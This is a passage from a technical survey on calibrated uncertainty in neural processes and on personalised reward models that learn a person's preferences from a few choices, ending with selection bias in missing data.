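Max pooling had the best averages, although the ranges overlap, and adding the mixture did not improve them. The attentive model's low scores are not directly comparable with the others, because it used a fixed noise variance while the other models learned theirs. Naderiparizi and colleagues fixed it because models of this kind, when they learn the variance, tended to end up with large noise and little spread in z. Such a model represents uncertainty about the task as noise in the outcome. Its forecast for a single pixel may still be right, but its samples of the whole image are too similar to one another.

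These averages are also a poor guide to very small context sets, since only about one set in forty would have had five pixels or fewer if all sizes were equally likely. To assess small sets separately, the paper uses the *inception score*, which is high when a classifier recognises each sample with confidence and the samples together cover many classes. Max pooling greatly improved this score when few pixels were known, but the benefit of the mixture was less clear.

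The inception score suits the paper's definition of calibrated uncertainty, which requires diverse samples when the context set is small and realistic samples at every size. Statistical calibration also requires the right proportions. Suppose the pixels imply an 80% chance that the digit is a 4 and a 20% chance that it is a 9. A model that draws sharp 4s and sharp 9s equally often puts the chance of a 9 at 50%, yet its inception score would be 2.0, against 1.65 for a model with the correct proportions. The score can therefore be higher for a model that is too uncertain, so the 2020 results do not establish statistical calibration. Naderiparizi and colleagues call measuring it an open problem.

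### Posterior contraction depends on which observations arrive

*Posterior contraction* is the narrowing of the posterior as observations accumulate. The architecture of a neural process doesn't force this, but trained networks do it. Naderiparizi and colleagues measured the entropy of q(z | C), which is low when the distribution is concentrated. The entropy fell as they added random pixels to the context, and kept falling at context sizes beyond those used in training.

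One possible explanation is that the network counts its observations and becomes more confident as the count grows. A classifier that received only the pooled code could predict the size of the context set fairly well, which supports this. But the count cannot be all that matters, since ten blank pixels from a corner give much less information about a digit than ten from the middle.

To separate the two effects, the researchers chose pixels greedily, one at a time. Under one rule, they chose the pixel that most reduced the entropy of q(z | C). Under the other, they chose the pixel that brought q(z | C) closest to the encoder's distribution for the whole image. Under both rules, the posterior shrank much faster than it did on average over 100 random sets of each size. Random sets contain few highly informative pixels. If 20 of an image's 784 pixels were highly informative, about 77% of random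 ten-pixel sets would contain none of them.

A curve of uncertainty against context size therefore averages over context sets that differ greatly in how informative they are. However, the experiment does not show that the faster contraction was justified. Both rules use pixel values that a real user would not yet have, and both rely on the network's own posterior. A rule that minimises entropy will pick any pixel that makes the network confident, even if that confidence is misplaced.

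### Context sizes that training did not cover

The count still matters when the observations are noisy. Return to the hurried and thrifty travellers, and ask one person the same question several times. The average of her encoded answers depends only on the share of fast choices. A network with mean pooling therefore gets the same code from four fast choices in five as from forty in fifty. Suppose that it trained only on people who gave fifty answers, and that it fits them perfectly:

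| Answers | Exact forecast of "fast" | Network trained on 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 fast out of 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 0 fast out of 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 fast out of 5 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2 fast out of 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 40 fast out of 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The network is overconfident with few answers because it treats them as though there were fifty. Conversely, a network trained only on sets of five answers would output 0.74 after forty fast choices in fifty, where 0.80 is correct, so its calibration would get worse as the context set grew. A network trained on both sizes equally often would output about 0.75 in both cases, which is right on average over the two sizes but wrong for each.

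Max pooling does worse in this example. Its code records only whether each answer has occurred at least once, so four fast choices in five look the same as one in five. Among people who gave five answers, including at least one of each kind, the best single forecast is 0.57, but the correct forecasts are 0.74 after four fast choices and 0.41 after one. Seeing a pixel again added nothing in the image experiments because its value was fixed, but a person's answers vary, so repeated answers carry information. The success of max pooling on images is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on people's choices.

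Real questions usually differ from one another, so the pooled code often contains some information about the number of answers, as the classifier experiment showed. With mean pooling, giving the network the count as an extra input would remove the ambiguity in the traveller example, but the network would still have to be trained on small sets to learn how to handle them. Hülskamp and colleagues found the same weakness in PFNs at context sizes that were rare in training.

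Some work on neural processes has concentrated on larger context sets. For example, in *Semi-Parametric Inducing Point Networks and Neural Processes*, Rastogi, Schiff and colleagues (2022) condense the context set into a smaller number of learned points, so that computation grows only linearly with the size of the context set. This makes training on large sets practical, but someone with five observations needs a network that has also been trained on sets of five.

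### Refining the posterior at test time

One can check the encoder of a latent neural process against its decoder. By Bayes' rule,

p(z | C) ∝ p(z) ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

where the product runs over the context points. The decoder supplies each factor in the product, so the right-hand side is easy to compute for any given z. What is hard is drawing samples from the distribution it defines, and the encoder is meant to be a shortcut for that.

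Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Scaling for Neural Processes*, tested the shortcut on a simple neural process trained on curves from a Gaussian process. They kept the network fixed and changed only how they drew z. Three slower sampling methods gave higher log-likelihoods than the encoder, whose results stopped improving after 15 to 25 draws. The test curves were new but came from the same distribution as the training curves, so the encoder's shortfall is amortisation error, not the effect of an unfamiliar task. Lee and colleagues report similar problems across several architectures and training losses, and conclude that the latent posterior is "frequently miscalibrated".

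They correct it with *sequential Monte Carlo*, which moves a population of draws, called particles, from the encoder's distribution towards the posterior in small steps:

1. Draw 50 values of z from the encoder's distribution and give them equal weight.
2. Use a second network to generate a "pseudo-context", which stands for further observations that might plausibly have followed. (The idea comes from martingale posteriors.)
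3. Set up a sequence of intermediate distributions that ends at the posterior.
4. Move each particle a short way towards higher probability under the current intermediate distribution, with a learned correction and some random noise.
5. Adjust the weights to compensate for the difference between where the particles went and where the next distribution would place them.
6. If a few particles hold nearly all the weight, draw a new population in proportion to the weights and make the weights equal again.
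7. Repeat steps 4 to 6, ten times by default, then average the decoder's forecasts using the final weights.

The intermediate distributions have the form

πₜ(z) ∝ p(z | C)^βₜ × [ g(z) × q(z | C, D′) ]^(1 − βₜ)

where D′ is the pseudo-context and g is a Gaussian with the encoder's mean but a fixed variance of 1. As βₜ rises to 1, the bracket drops out and only the posterior is left.

In the traveller example, suppose the encoder drew 25 hurried particles and 25 thrifty ones without using her five answers. Weighting by the likelihood of those answers gives each hurried particle 5.3 times the weight of a thrifty one, so the hurried particles together have the correct 84% of the total weight. The *effective sample size*, 1/Σwᵢ² for weights that add up to one, is 34 out of 50. The method resamples only when this falls below 30% of the number of particles, here 15. But if the encoder had drawn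 no thrifty particles, weighting could not add any, which is why the method also moves the particles.

The table gives target log-likelihoods, where higher is better. The second and third rows show results for a network pretrained on functions with three or four inputs and tested on functions with one. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers adapted the latent part of the network with extra data. The trained sampler also used extra data, while the untrained one used plain gradient steps.

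| Test | Encoder alone | Fine-tuned | Untrained sampler | Trained sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural process, familiar curves | 0.352 | 0.382 | 0.405 | 0.430 |
| One-input curves | 0.419 | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.661 |
| One-input curves, altered settings | −0.197 | 0.108 | 0.170 | 0.362 |
| Handwritten characters | 0.574 | 0.601 | 0.591 | 0.620 |

A further experiment helps explain the large gain in the second row. When Lee and colleagues let g keep the encoder's learned variance, the score dropped from 0.661 to 0.463, below the untrained sampler's 0.484. They attribute this to the encoder underestimating its uncertainty. If so, much of the gain came from discarding the encoder's learned variance, which is supposed to represent uncertainty about the task.

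This is good evidence that better draws of z improve the forecasts, but weaker evidence about calibration with only a few observations. The main results are log-likelihoods, which can rise because the forecasts are better centred or because their width is more accurate. These results are not broken down by context set size. The sampler is also trained directly to increase log-likelihood, so a higher score does not prove that the particles follow the posterior more closely. Even perfect sampling would give only the posterior implied by the decoder and the assumed prior, either of which may be wrong. The method also loses some of the speed of amortised inference because each new task needs its own gradient computations.

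### Distance from the observations

In *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025) argue that a single latent variable for the whole task does not capture how a target relates to nearby observations. Their model also gives each target its own latent variable, whose distribution depends on how close the target is to the observations.

The network measures this closeness in a learned representation h, and ordinary training can distort distances there, so that very different inputs end up side by side. A penalty on the weights therefore encourages h to satisfy

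L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ d( h(x), h(x′) ) ≤ L₂ d(x, x′)

for positive constants L₁ and L₂. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound prevents a small change in the input from causing a large jump in the representation.

Venkataramanan and Denzler say that when a target is far from all the observations, its attention weights tend towards zero and the local latent variable returns to a broad default. But their formula normalises the weights to add up to one, so they cannot all tend towards zero. A single context point gets a weight of one however far away the target is. The forecast may still widen because the decoder also receives the target's position in the representation, but the attention formula does not ensure it.

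On simulated curves, the new model had the highest log-likelihood for all three types tested. The results for *expected calibration error* (ECE), which summarises the gaps between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, are less clear:

| Type of curve | ECE, distance-informed model | ECE, best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.093 ± 0.054 | 0.101 ± 0.032 |
| Rougher (Matérn) | 0.083 ± 0.010 | 0.078 ± 0.014 |
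| Periodic | 0.074 ± 0.022 | 0.091 ± 0.010 |

The distance-informed model had the lowest (best) score on two of the three types, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On each of three real regression datasets, with 30 context points, it had the lowest ECE, at 0.083 to 0.088.

The simulated tests pooled context sets of all sizes from 3 to 50, and sets of five or fewer make up about 6% of that range. If a model's calibration error were 0.30 on those sets and 0.08 on the rest, the average would be about 0.094, close to the figures in the table. Venkataramanan and Denzler varied the context size in one experiment, on photographs from ten classes, and found an ECE between 0.010 and 0.015 at every size. But the smallest set had 50 photographs. The classes were also the same in every episode, so the network could learn them in training and had little need of the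 context set. Accuracy was about 92% with either 50 or 500 photographs.

For tabular models, the comparison by Johnson and colleagues does report results separately for different numbers of observations. TabPFN's wide intervals on the buckling problem with 40 observations suggest underconfidence, whereas Lee and colleagues found overconfidence. But 40 observations is still eight times as many as the traveller's five answers.

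A more direct test would fix the context size at five, draw many new tasks, and compare the model's probabilities with the outcomes. With 1,000 forecasts near 0.7, one from each task, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a miscalibration of five points. This is easy with simulated tasks, but with real people, each forecast needs a different person and at least one recorded answer that the model was not given.

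## How much can a few choices reveal about what a person wants?

Developers of language models already collect data on what people like by showing someone two responses to the same prompt and recording which one she prefers. The two responses and her choice make up a *preference pair*. A few preference pairs from one person can serve as a context set. The target is then a new pair, for which the model must predict her choice.

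### One reward for everyone

The usual model of such choices dates from 1952 and is named after Bradley and Terry. It gives each option a number r, its *reward*, and the probability that a person chooses option a over option b is

p(a ≻ b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Developers usually train a neural network with the log loss to compute the reward r, and then train the language model to write responses with high reward.

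Standard practice fits a single r to everyone's choices. Suppose half of the users like long answers and half like short ones, with a reward difference of 2 in each case. The first group chooses the long answer 88% of the time and the second 12%, which averages to 50%, so the fitted difference is 0. This model is calibrated over the whole population, like the forecaster who always stated the base rate, but it can't predict anyone's choice.

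With three options, averaging can even rank one option above another that most people prefer. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that a single reward fitted to everyone's choices ranks options by *Borda count*, which is how often each one beats the alternatives. Suppose 60% of people rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. Then A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so B gets the higher reward although most people prefer A.

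Using the average preference more cleverly does not help much. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. A model that always gives the majority's choice leaves 49% of people unhappy, and one that mixes the two responses in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. To do better, the model has to know something about the person before it answers.

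### Conditioning the reward on a person's choices

The model that Kobalczyk and colleagues propose, NP-BTL, puts a neural process in front of the Bradley–Terry formula. Each person has her own reward function r(y; z), where the latent variable z stands for her tastes, and the probability to compute is the familiar average over what remains unknown about her:

p(a ≻ b | C) = ∫ σ( r(a; z) − r(b; z) ) p(z | C) dz

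Like a conditional neural process, the network encodes each preference pair, with the chosen option first, and averages the encodings. It then turns the average into a code for the person. The decoder takes this code and one option and outputs a reward. The forecast is σ of the difference between the two options' rewards. Each training episode uses one user's choices, with 0 to 10 pairs as the context set and 20 as targets.

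The simplest test has two equally common types of user, and the options are numbers between 0 and 1. Both types value an option y at y if it is no greater than 0.5. Above 0.5, one type values it at 2y and the other at 1 − y. Users always choose the option they value more.

In this example, the two types disagree on half of all random pairs, so each context pair has an even chance of revealing the user's type. Until one does, the best possible forecaster, an exact Bayesian, gets 75% of the targets right on average. After n context pairs, its expected accuracy is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5ⁿ.

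| Preference pairs given | NP-BTL accuracy | Exact Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 99.98% |

(The paper's appendix gives the range of options as −1 to 1, but then a model that ignored the context would get about 94% right instead of the reported 75%.)

The network clearly learns to use the choices, but it needs about three pairs to do what an exact Bayesian does with one. This gap is amortisation error, since the test users come from the same population as the training users. The paper gives a maximum of 50 weight updates for this experiment, so longer training might close part of the gap.

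### What one choice gives away

How much a choice reveals about what a person wants depends on the pair of options they chose between. Kobalczyk and colleagues derive this for options with two qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty. Each quality follows a standard normal distribution across options, and the correlation between them is ρ. Half of the users always choose the more helpful option, and half always choose the more honest one. A forecaster sees one choice and guesses which type of user made it.

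Take a user who cares about helpfulness. The option she chose is the more helpful one. If it is also the less honest one, a user who cares about honesty would have chosen the other, so her choice settles her type and the guess is right. If it is also the more honest one, both types would have made the same choice. The forecaster is back to 50–50 and guesses wrong half the time. So

error = ½ P( the chosen option is also more honest | it is more helpful )

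Write X₀ for the difference in helpfulness between two random options and X₁ for the difference in honesty. Because P(X₀ > 0) is ½, the error equals P(X₀ > 0 and X₁ > 0). To find this probability, write X₁ as ρX₀ + √(1 − ρ²) W, where W is independent of X₀ and has the same distribution. The point (X₀, W) then lies in a uniformly random direction from the origin. The two conditions pick out a wedge of directions with angle π/2 + arcsin(ρ), and dividing by the full circle, 2π, gives

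error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

The *conflict rate* is the share of pairs on which the types disagree, and it equals one minus twice the forecaster's error after one pair. With several independent pairs, the forecaster has to guess only if the types agree on all of them, so the error after n pairs is ½(1 − conflict rate)ⁿ.

| Correlation ρ | Conflict rate | Error after one pair | Error after five pairs |
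|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 37% | 12% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

At ρ = −1, the more helpful response is always the less honest one, so a single choice is enough to reveal which quality the person prefers. At ρ = 1, the more helpful response is always the more honest one too, so no number of choices can reveal this. For values in between, how much the choices reveal depends on the number of conflicting pairs in the context set. Five pairs at ρ = 0.7 include only 1.3 conflicting pairs on average.

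A well-calibrated model can still have a high error in this table. After a pair on which both types agree, a forecaster who gives each type a 50% chance is exactly right. The model would be miscalibrated only if it became more confident simply because it had seen another answer.

Failing to identify the type doesn't always matter either. At ρ = 1 the two types choose identically, so the same forecast works for both. At lower values of ρ, a wrong guess about the type leads to a wrong forecast only on a conflicting target. If the targets resemble the context pairs, the share of wrong forecasts after one pair is therefore 9% at ρ = 0.7 and 12.5% at ρ = 0. A wrong guess can matter more when the targets differ from the context pairs, for example when someone has answered five easy questions on which everybody agrees and the model must then predict her choice on a divisive one.

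Kobalczyk and colleagues trained four networks on simulated options, with correlations of −1, −0.7, 0 and 0.7, and gave each network a single pair. All four had close to the lowest possible error, but the error rose with the correlation in the training data. A network trained on few conflicting pairs has few examples from which to learn to tell the types apart.

### Helpfulness against honesty

A harder test used UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts and language-model responses with scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Half of the simulated users chose the response with the higher helpfulness score, and half chose the one with the higher honesty score. The network received only the users' choices and the texts, which a language model had converted to vectors.

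In the main experiment, the researchers kept only conflicting pairs, about 28,800 of them for training. Because the two halves of the population always disagreed on these pairs, a single reward function got 50% of the choices right. With ten pairs in the context set, NP-BTL nearly matched models trained on only one type of user. The approach also worked when the researchers used the code to adjust a small language model directly.

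The formula implies that one conflicting pair should have been enough, but it assumes that the forecaster can see both qualities. The network had to infer from the text which response was more helpful and which was more honest, and several pairs give it more chances to get that right. A network may therefore need more choices than the formula implies, because it reads the options imperfectly.

The researchers then varied the conflict rate among the context pairs while keeping every target conflicting. Accuracy fell as fewer of the context pairs conflicted, and a network trained on a 50% conflict rate did much worse than those trained on 75% or 100%. In another experiment, they added a third type of user, who valued truthfulness. The codes for honesty and truthfulness overlapped more than the others, probably because responses that score well on one tend to score well on the other.

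### A fixed code, judged by accuracy

These experiments measure how often the model ranks two options correctly, which gives very little information about its probabilities. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave each ranking, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but it would change a forecast of 0.60 to 0.98.

There is also reason to expect some miscalibration. The paper's version of NP-BTL turns the context set into one fixed code, with no distribution over z. Kobalczyk and colleagues present the fixed code for simplicity and mention that a neural process can use a distribution instead. In the first section, a fixed code did not harm forecasts for single targets because the decoder could output any probability. Here the decoder scores each option separately, which limits the combinations of probabilities it can produce.

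Suppose two types of person are equally plausible after the context set. One ranks A above B above C, with a reward difference of 2 at each step, and the other is indifferent. The correct forecast is 0.69 that the person chooses A over B, 0.69 that they choose B over C, and 0.74 that they choose A over C. No single set of rewards produces all three probabilities, because under the Bradley–Terry formula the first two imply a probability of 0.83 for A over C. Averaging over types gives a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, which is generally not itself a Bradley–Terry model.

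Even a perfectly trained NP-BTL would therefore have to compromise while the person's type is in doubt, which is when calibration matters most. Nobody knows how large the resulting errors are on real preference data. Averaging the forecasts over several draws of z would remove the restriction, but the model would then need the same kind of approximate objective as latent neural processes.

### Models that keep a distribution over the person

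Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, does keep such a distribution. It encodes a person's choices into a latent variable and conditions the reward on that variable. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding of *posterior collapse* when people supply only a few choices, where the distribution over the person stays much the same whatever she chooses. A collapsed model forecasts for the average person and, like the base-rate forecaster, could still pass a calibration test.

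Lee and colleagues propose an alternative, variational reward factorization (VRF). It assumes that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared base rewards, one of which might favour concise answers and another empathetic ones. Only the weights differ from person to person. The encoder turns each preference pair into a Gaussian with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and multiplies the Gaussians together:

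1/σ² = Σᵢ 1/σᵢ² and μ = σ² Σᵢ μᵢ/σᵢ²

A pair that reveals little about the person can get a large σᵢ² and then hardly counts, as it should if everyone would answer it alike. But each additional pair makes σ² smaller, even if it contradicts the earlier ones. Two pairs with variances of 1 give a combined variance of ½ whether their means are −2 and 2 or both 0. When a person's choices conflict, the formula therefore gives a large variance only if the variances of her individual pairs are already large.

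The model compares the resulting Gaussian with one Gaussian for each base reward and gives more weight to the bases that lie closer. For a new pair, let dₖ be the difference in base reward k between the two options and wₖ the person's weight on it. The forecast is

σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) ), with m = Σₖ wₖdₖ and v = Σₖ wₖ(dₖ − m)²

so disagreement among the bases pulls the probability towards 0.5. With two equally weighted bases and differences of 3 and −1, m is 1 and v is 4. The forecast is 0.65, where the plain Bradley–Terry formula would give 0.73.

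Whether 0.65 is better depends on what the equal weights mean. If they mean that the person has one of the two tastes and each is equally likely, the correct forecast is the average of σ(3) and σ(−1), or 0.61. If they mean that she values both qualities equally, her reward difference is 1 and the correct forecast is 0.73. The weights are the same in both cases, so someone with mixed tastes would keep getting the underconfident forecast even after a thousand answers, unless training had rescaled the base rewards to compensate.

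Unlike most work in this area, the paper reports calibration. The comparison is with a single Bradley–Terry reward for everyone, and lower is better throughout:

| Data | Log score, single reward | Log score, VRF | ECE, single reward | ECE, VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users, very diverse) | 0.258 | 0.175 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| PRISM (crowdworkers rating chatbots) | 0.686 | 0.635 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
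| TL;DR (summaries, 100 training pairs per person) | 0.757 | 0.686 | 0.135 | 0.076 |
| TL;DR (summaries, 150 training pairs per person) | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.116 | 0.122 |

The PRISM result is the most encouraging, because expected calibration error fell by two thirds with real people who supplied about nine or ten pairs each. The gain on PersonalLLM is smaller than the variation between runs. The log scores on TL;DR are poor. Always predicting 50% would score 0.693, and VRF is barely better than that with 100 training pairs per person and worse with 150.

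The figures also pool people who were in the training data with people who were not, so they don't isolate the few-shot case, and new users in TL;DR supplied 50 pairs each. The single reward function is a weak baseline. It was overconfident on some of these datasets, so shrinking all its rewards by a constant factor might have recovered part of the improvement without any uncertainty about the person. A comparison with VPL, or with VRF's weights in the plain formula, would better show whether the distribution over the person helps.

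### Are yes-or-no answers enough?

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a model given only binary choices cannot adapt in context to people unlike those it was trained on, even with unlimited data, and that response times supply the missing information.

The theorem concerns a transformer with a single linear attention layer. The reward is linear in known features of the options, so a vector θ represents a person's preferences, and she chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The layer multiplies each feature difference by +1 or −1, depending on her choice, and averages the results. It then applies a fixed matrix, learned in training, to estimate θ. With unlimited data, the average converges to a nonlinear function of θ, so no single matrix can recover every θ from it.

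An example with one feature shows this. Suppose the options always differ by 1, so that a person with θ = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time and a person with θ = 3 picks it 95% of the time. If we count each better choice as +1 and each worse choice as −1, their averages are 0.46 and 0.91. A multiplier that turns 0.46 into the correct estimate of 1 turns 0.91 into 1.96 instead of 3, so the forecast for the second person is 88% instead of 95%.

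But the answers contained enough information to recover both people's preferences exactly, since the log-odds of 73% and 95% are 1 and 3. Ordinary logistic regression also recovers θ from enough binary choices if the features vary in every direction. The theorem identifies a real limit of linear attention, but it does not support the paper's wider claim about expressive transformers. Sun and colleagues list the linear layer as a limitation.

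Response times may still help when answers are few, because estimating how often someone picks an option takes many choices, whereas a quick decision hints at a strong preference straight away. The paper uses a *drift-diffusion* model, in which evidence for one option builds up at a rate equal to the reward difference δ, plus random noise, until it reaches a threshold. With the choice coded as z = ±1 and the time as t, this model implies

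δ = E[z] / (2 E[t])

The ratio of average choice to average time is proportional to the reward difference δ, so a linear layer can now recover θ. For δ = 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23 (in the model's units), a ratio of 2. For δ = 3, they are 0.91 and 0.15, a ratio of about 6.

Besides recorded decision times, the guarantee requires that the features are known, that decision times follow this model with the same threshold for everyone, and that K people with identical tastes answer each question so that their choices and times can be averaged. The error vanishes only as both K and the number of questions grow. When one person answers five questions, K is only 1. The model also leaves out reading time, which would probably obscure the information in decision times when the options are long texts.

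In simulations with a small GPT-2 network, accuracy on unfamiliar people rose from 69% to 88% when the network had response times, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 93% to 91%. The real data came from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks:

| Choices given | New group, choices only | New group, with response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

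The benefit was small with four answers and grew with more. The participants had also rated every snack beforehand, and the features came from those ratings. These results again measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether a faster answer makes a forecast more confident by the right amount.

### Which questions, and how many?

Barreto and colleagues keep binary choices but change how the model learns from them. They also write a person's reward as a weighted sum of shared features, which they learn from many raters. For a new person, they hold the features fixed and find her weights by logistic regression. That step isn't linear in the choices, so the theorem about linear attention does not apply to it.

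One study simulated users who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 possible users. Its model correctly predicted about 70% of a new user's choices after 10 examples and adapted well with 30. The model had to learn its features from data that identified the raters. When the researchers refitted only the last layer of a reward model trained without rater identities for each user, it did no better than with no adaptation.

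Ten answers gave 97% accuracy with Kobalczyk's two types and 70% here, and the number of types explains much of the difference. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. One answer can separate two types, but identifying one of 8,192 equally likely users takes at least 13, even if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly and nobody answers carelessly. Five answers can distinguish at most 32 kinds of person, so any finer distinction has to come from the prior, which is what the model learned about other people.

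That makes it important how many other people there were. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a model's training loss and its loss over the whole population, for m raters who give n answers each. The main term grows with

√( (within/n + between)/m )

where "within" is the variance of the loss over one person's answers and "between" is the variance of the average loss from person to person. More answers per rater reduce only the first. If the variances are 0.09 and 0.01, then 1,000 answers from ten people give 0.033, and 1,000 answers from 1,000 people give 0.010. The bound favours one answer per rater, although a model like NP-BTL needs at least two from each, one for the context set and one to predict.

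A model can also make better use of its few answers by choosing the questions. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same kind of weighted sum and keep a matrix H that records how much the answers so far have revealed about each combination of weights:

H = Σₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ) φₛφₛᵀ + βI

Here φₛ is the difference in features between the two options in question s, pₛ is the predicted probability of her choice, and β is a small constant. The next question should vary the features in the direction where H is smallest. Suppose a person has answered five questions, each with a forecast near 50%, in which the two responses differed by one unit of length but were equally formal. With β = 1, the entry of H for length is about 2.25 and the entry for formality is still 1, so the system should next generate a formal response and an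 informal one for her to choose between.

With questions chosen like this, 15 answers did as well as more than 40 answers to random questions. Choosing a question using only earlier answers need not bias the posterior, as long as the model takes those answers into account. The uncertainty measure works well for ranking questions, but it is not a calibrated interval for the person's tastes. The proven version includes a factor that grows exponentially. This factor cancels when comparing candidate questions, but it would make an actual interval too wide to be useful.

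Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods on simulated users by measuring how often a judge preferred the personalised response to the default one. Their method scored 77% after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. VPL scored 78%, 80% and 80%, so it was at least as good after 5 answers but did not improve between 10 and 20.

They also tested their method on 28 volunteers, who each answered 15 questions and then compared personalised responses with GPT-4o's defaults. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses 67% of the time (95% interval: 57% to 77%). Predicting real choices has proved harder. On PRISM, Lee and colleagues gave VRF about ten pairs from each new person, and it correctly predicted 61.6% of that person's other choices. The single reward function, which used no information about the individual, correctly predicted 60.2%.

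## When does the way observations were selected change the right answer?

A system that chooses its own questions, like the one Shenfeld and colleagues built, records every answer it gets. But in much of the data on what people like, whether an observation reaches the model depends on what it would have shown. For example, people rate films they loved and forget to rate ones they switched off.

Take someone who likes exactly half of the films she sees but reports a dislike only a quarter as often as a like. If she reports 40 of every 50 films she likes, she reports 10 of every 50 she dislikes, so 80% of her reports are likes. Here the latent variable z is the share of films that she likes. Suppose a model starts with a uniform prior over z and treats her reports as a random sample of her opinions:

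| Reports | Likes among them | Posterior mean of z | Central 90% interval | How often such an interval contains 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.42–0.94 | 67% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.90 | 9% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.73–0.86 | almost never |

(The last column covers all the sets of reports she might send, including those with more or fewer likes than the second column gives.)

After 4 likes in 5 reports, the true value of 0.5 is still inside the interval. After 80 in 100, the posterior has a mean of 0.794 and a standard deviation of 0.040, so the true value is more than seven standard deviations from the mean. Her reporting habit multiplies the odds of a like by four however many reports there are, while the interval narrows roughly with the square root of their number, so more data make the model more confident in a wrong estimate.

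Testing the model on held-out reports would not expose this. Those reports have passed through the same filter, so about 80% of them are likes too, and a forecast of 0.79 is well calibrated for the next *report* but wrong for the next *film*. A neural process trained and tested only on people's reviews could therefore test well and still be wrong about what they like.

### The condition for ignoring selection

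Donald Rubin set out the general condition in 1976, in the work that founded the modern theory of missing data. Write M for the outcomes that stayed out of the context set C, and S for the record of which outcomes entered it. Arruda, Chervet and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference*, give the correct posterior in essentially this form:

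p(z | C, S) ∝ p(z) ∫ p(C, M | z) p(S | C, M, z) dM

The last factor is the selection mechanism, the probability that exactly these outcomes would reach the model. If it depends only on the inputs and the outcomes in C, it doesn't involve the unseen outcomes M or the latent variable z, so it moves outside the integral and cancels. This leaves the ordinary posterior, proportional to p(z) p(C | z), and the selection is called *ignorable*. If the mechanism depends on M or z, it stays inside the integral and changes the answer.

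Statisticians call data *missing completely at random* when selection depends on nothing relevant, *missing at random* when it depends only on information available to the model, and *not missing at random* otherwise. The name "missing at random" is misleading, because it can apply even when someone carefully chose which data to collect.

The prior must also treat any unknown features of the mechanism, such as how talkative a person is, as independent of z. If talkative people tend to like more films, the number of reports someone sends is itself evidence about her taste.

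In the film example, the mechanism depends on M, because a film is more likely to be missing if she disliked it. The correct probability that a given report is a like is

z / ( z + (1 − z)/4 )

which is 0.8 when z is 0.5. With this in place of z in the likelihood, 4 likes in 5 reports give a posterior mean of 0.53 and an interval from 0.21 to 0.86. After 80 likes in 100, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation 0.06. A random sample of 100 films would have given 0.05, so the filter costs a little information even when the model knows all about it.

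This correction needs only the ratio of the two reporting rates. If the model is also given the rates themselves and the number of films she saw, it can use the films she didn't report as evidence too. Suppose she reports 80% of likes and 20% of dislikes, and sent 50 reports after seeing 100 films. The reports alone give a standard deviation of about 0.09. Including the 50 unreported films reduces it to about 0.06, because she is four times as likely not to report a film she disliked as one she liked.

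### Random samples, chosen questions and volunteered reports

Random sampling satisfies the condition trivially, and it is how neural processes and PFNs normally get their context sets in training.

Questions that the model chooses also satisfy it, provided that each choice depends only on earlier answers. The probability of the whole record is then a product of terms for choosing each question given the record so far and terms for each answer given the question and z. The terms for choosing questions don't contain z, so only the answers carry information about the person. The same applies to deciding when to stop. Suppose a system asks our viewer about random films until she dislikes one. She likes half of all films, but the share of likes among her answers in each run would average 31%. The ordinary posterior is still correct despite this unrepresentative context set, because the stopping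 rule depends only on answers the model has seen.

(A trained network might still handle such a context set badly if few like it occurred in training, but that would be amortisation error.)

Arruda and colleagues also warn about population averages. Suppose a person likes 90% of comedies and 30% of dramas, and a system asks about comedies 80% of the time. A model given each film's genre can forecast both rates correctly. But 78% of her answers are likes, whereas she would like only 60% of a collection with equal numbers of each genre. Selection by genre is ignorable when predicting whether she will like a particular comedy, but estimating her overall average requires weighting the genres by their true shares of the collection.

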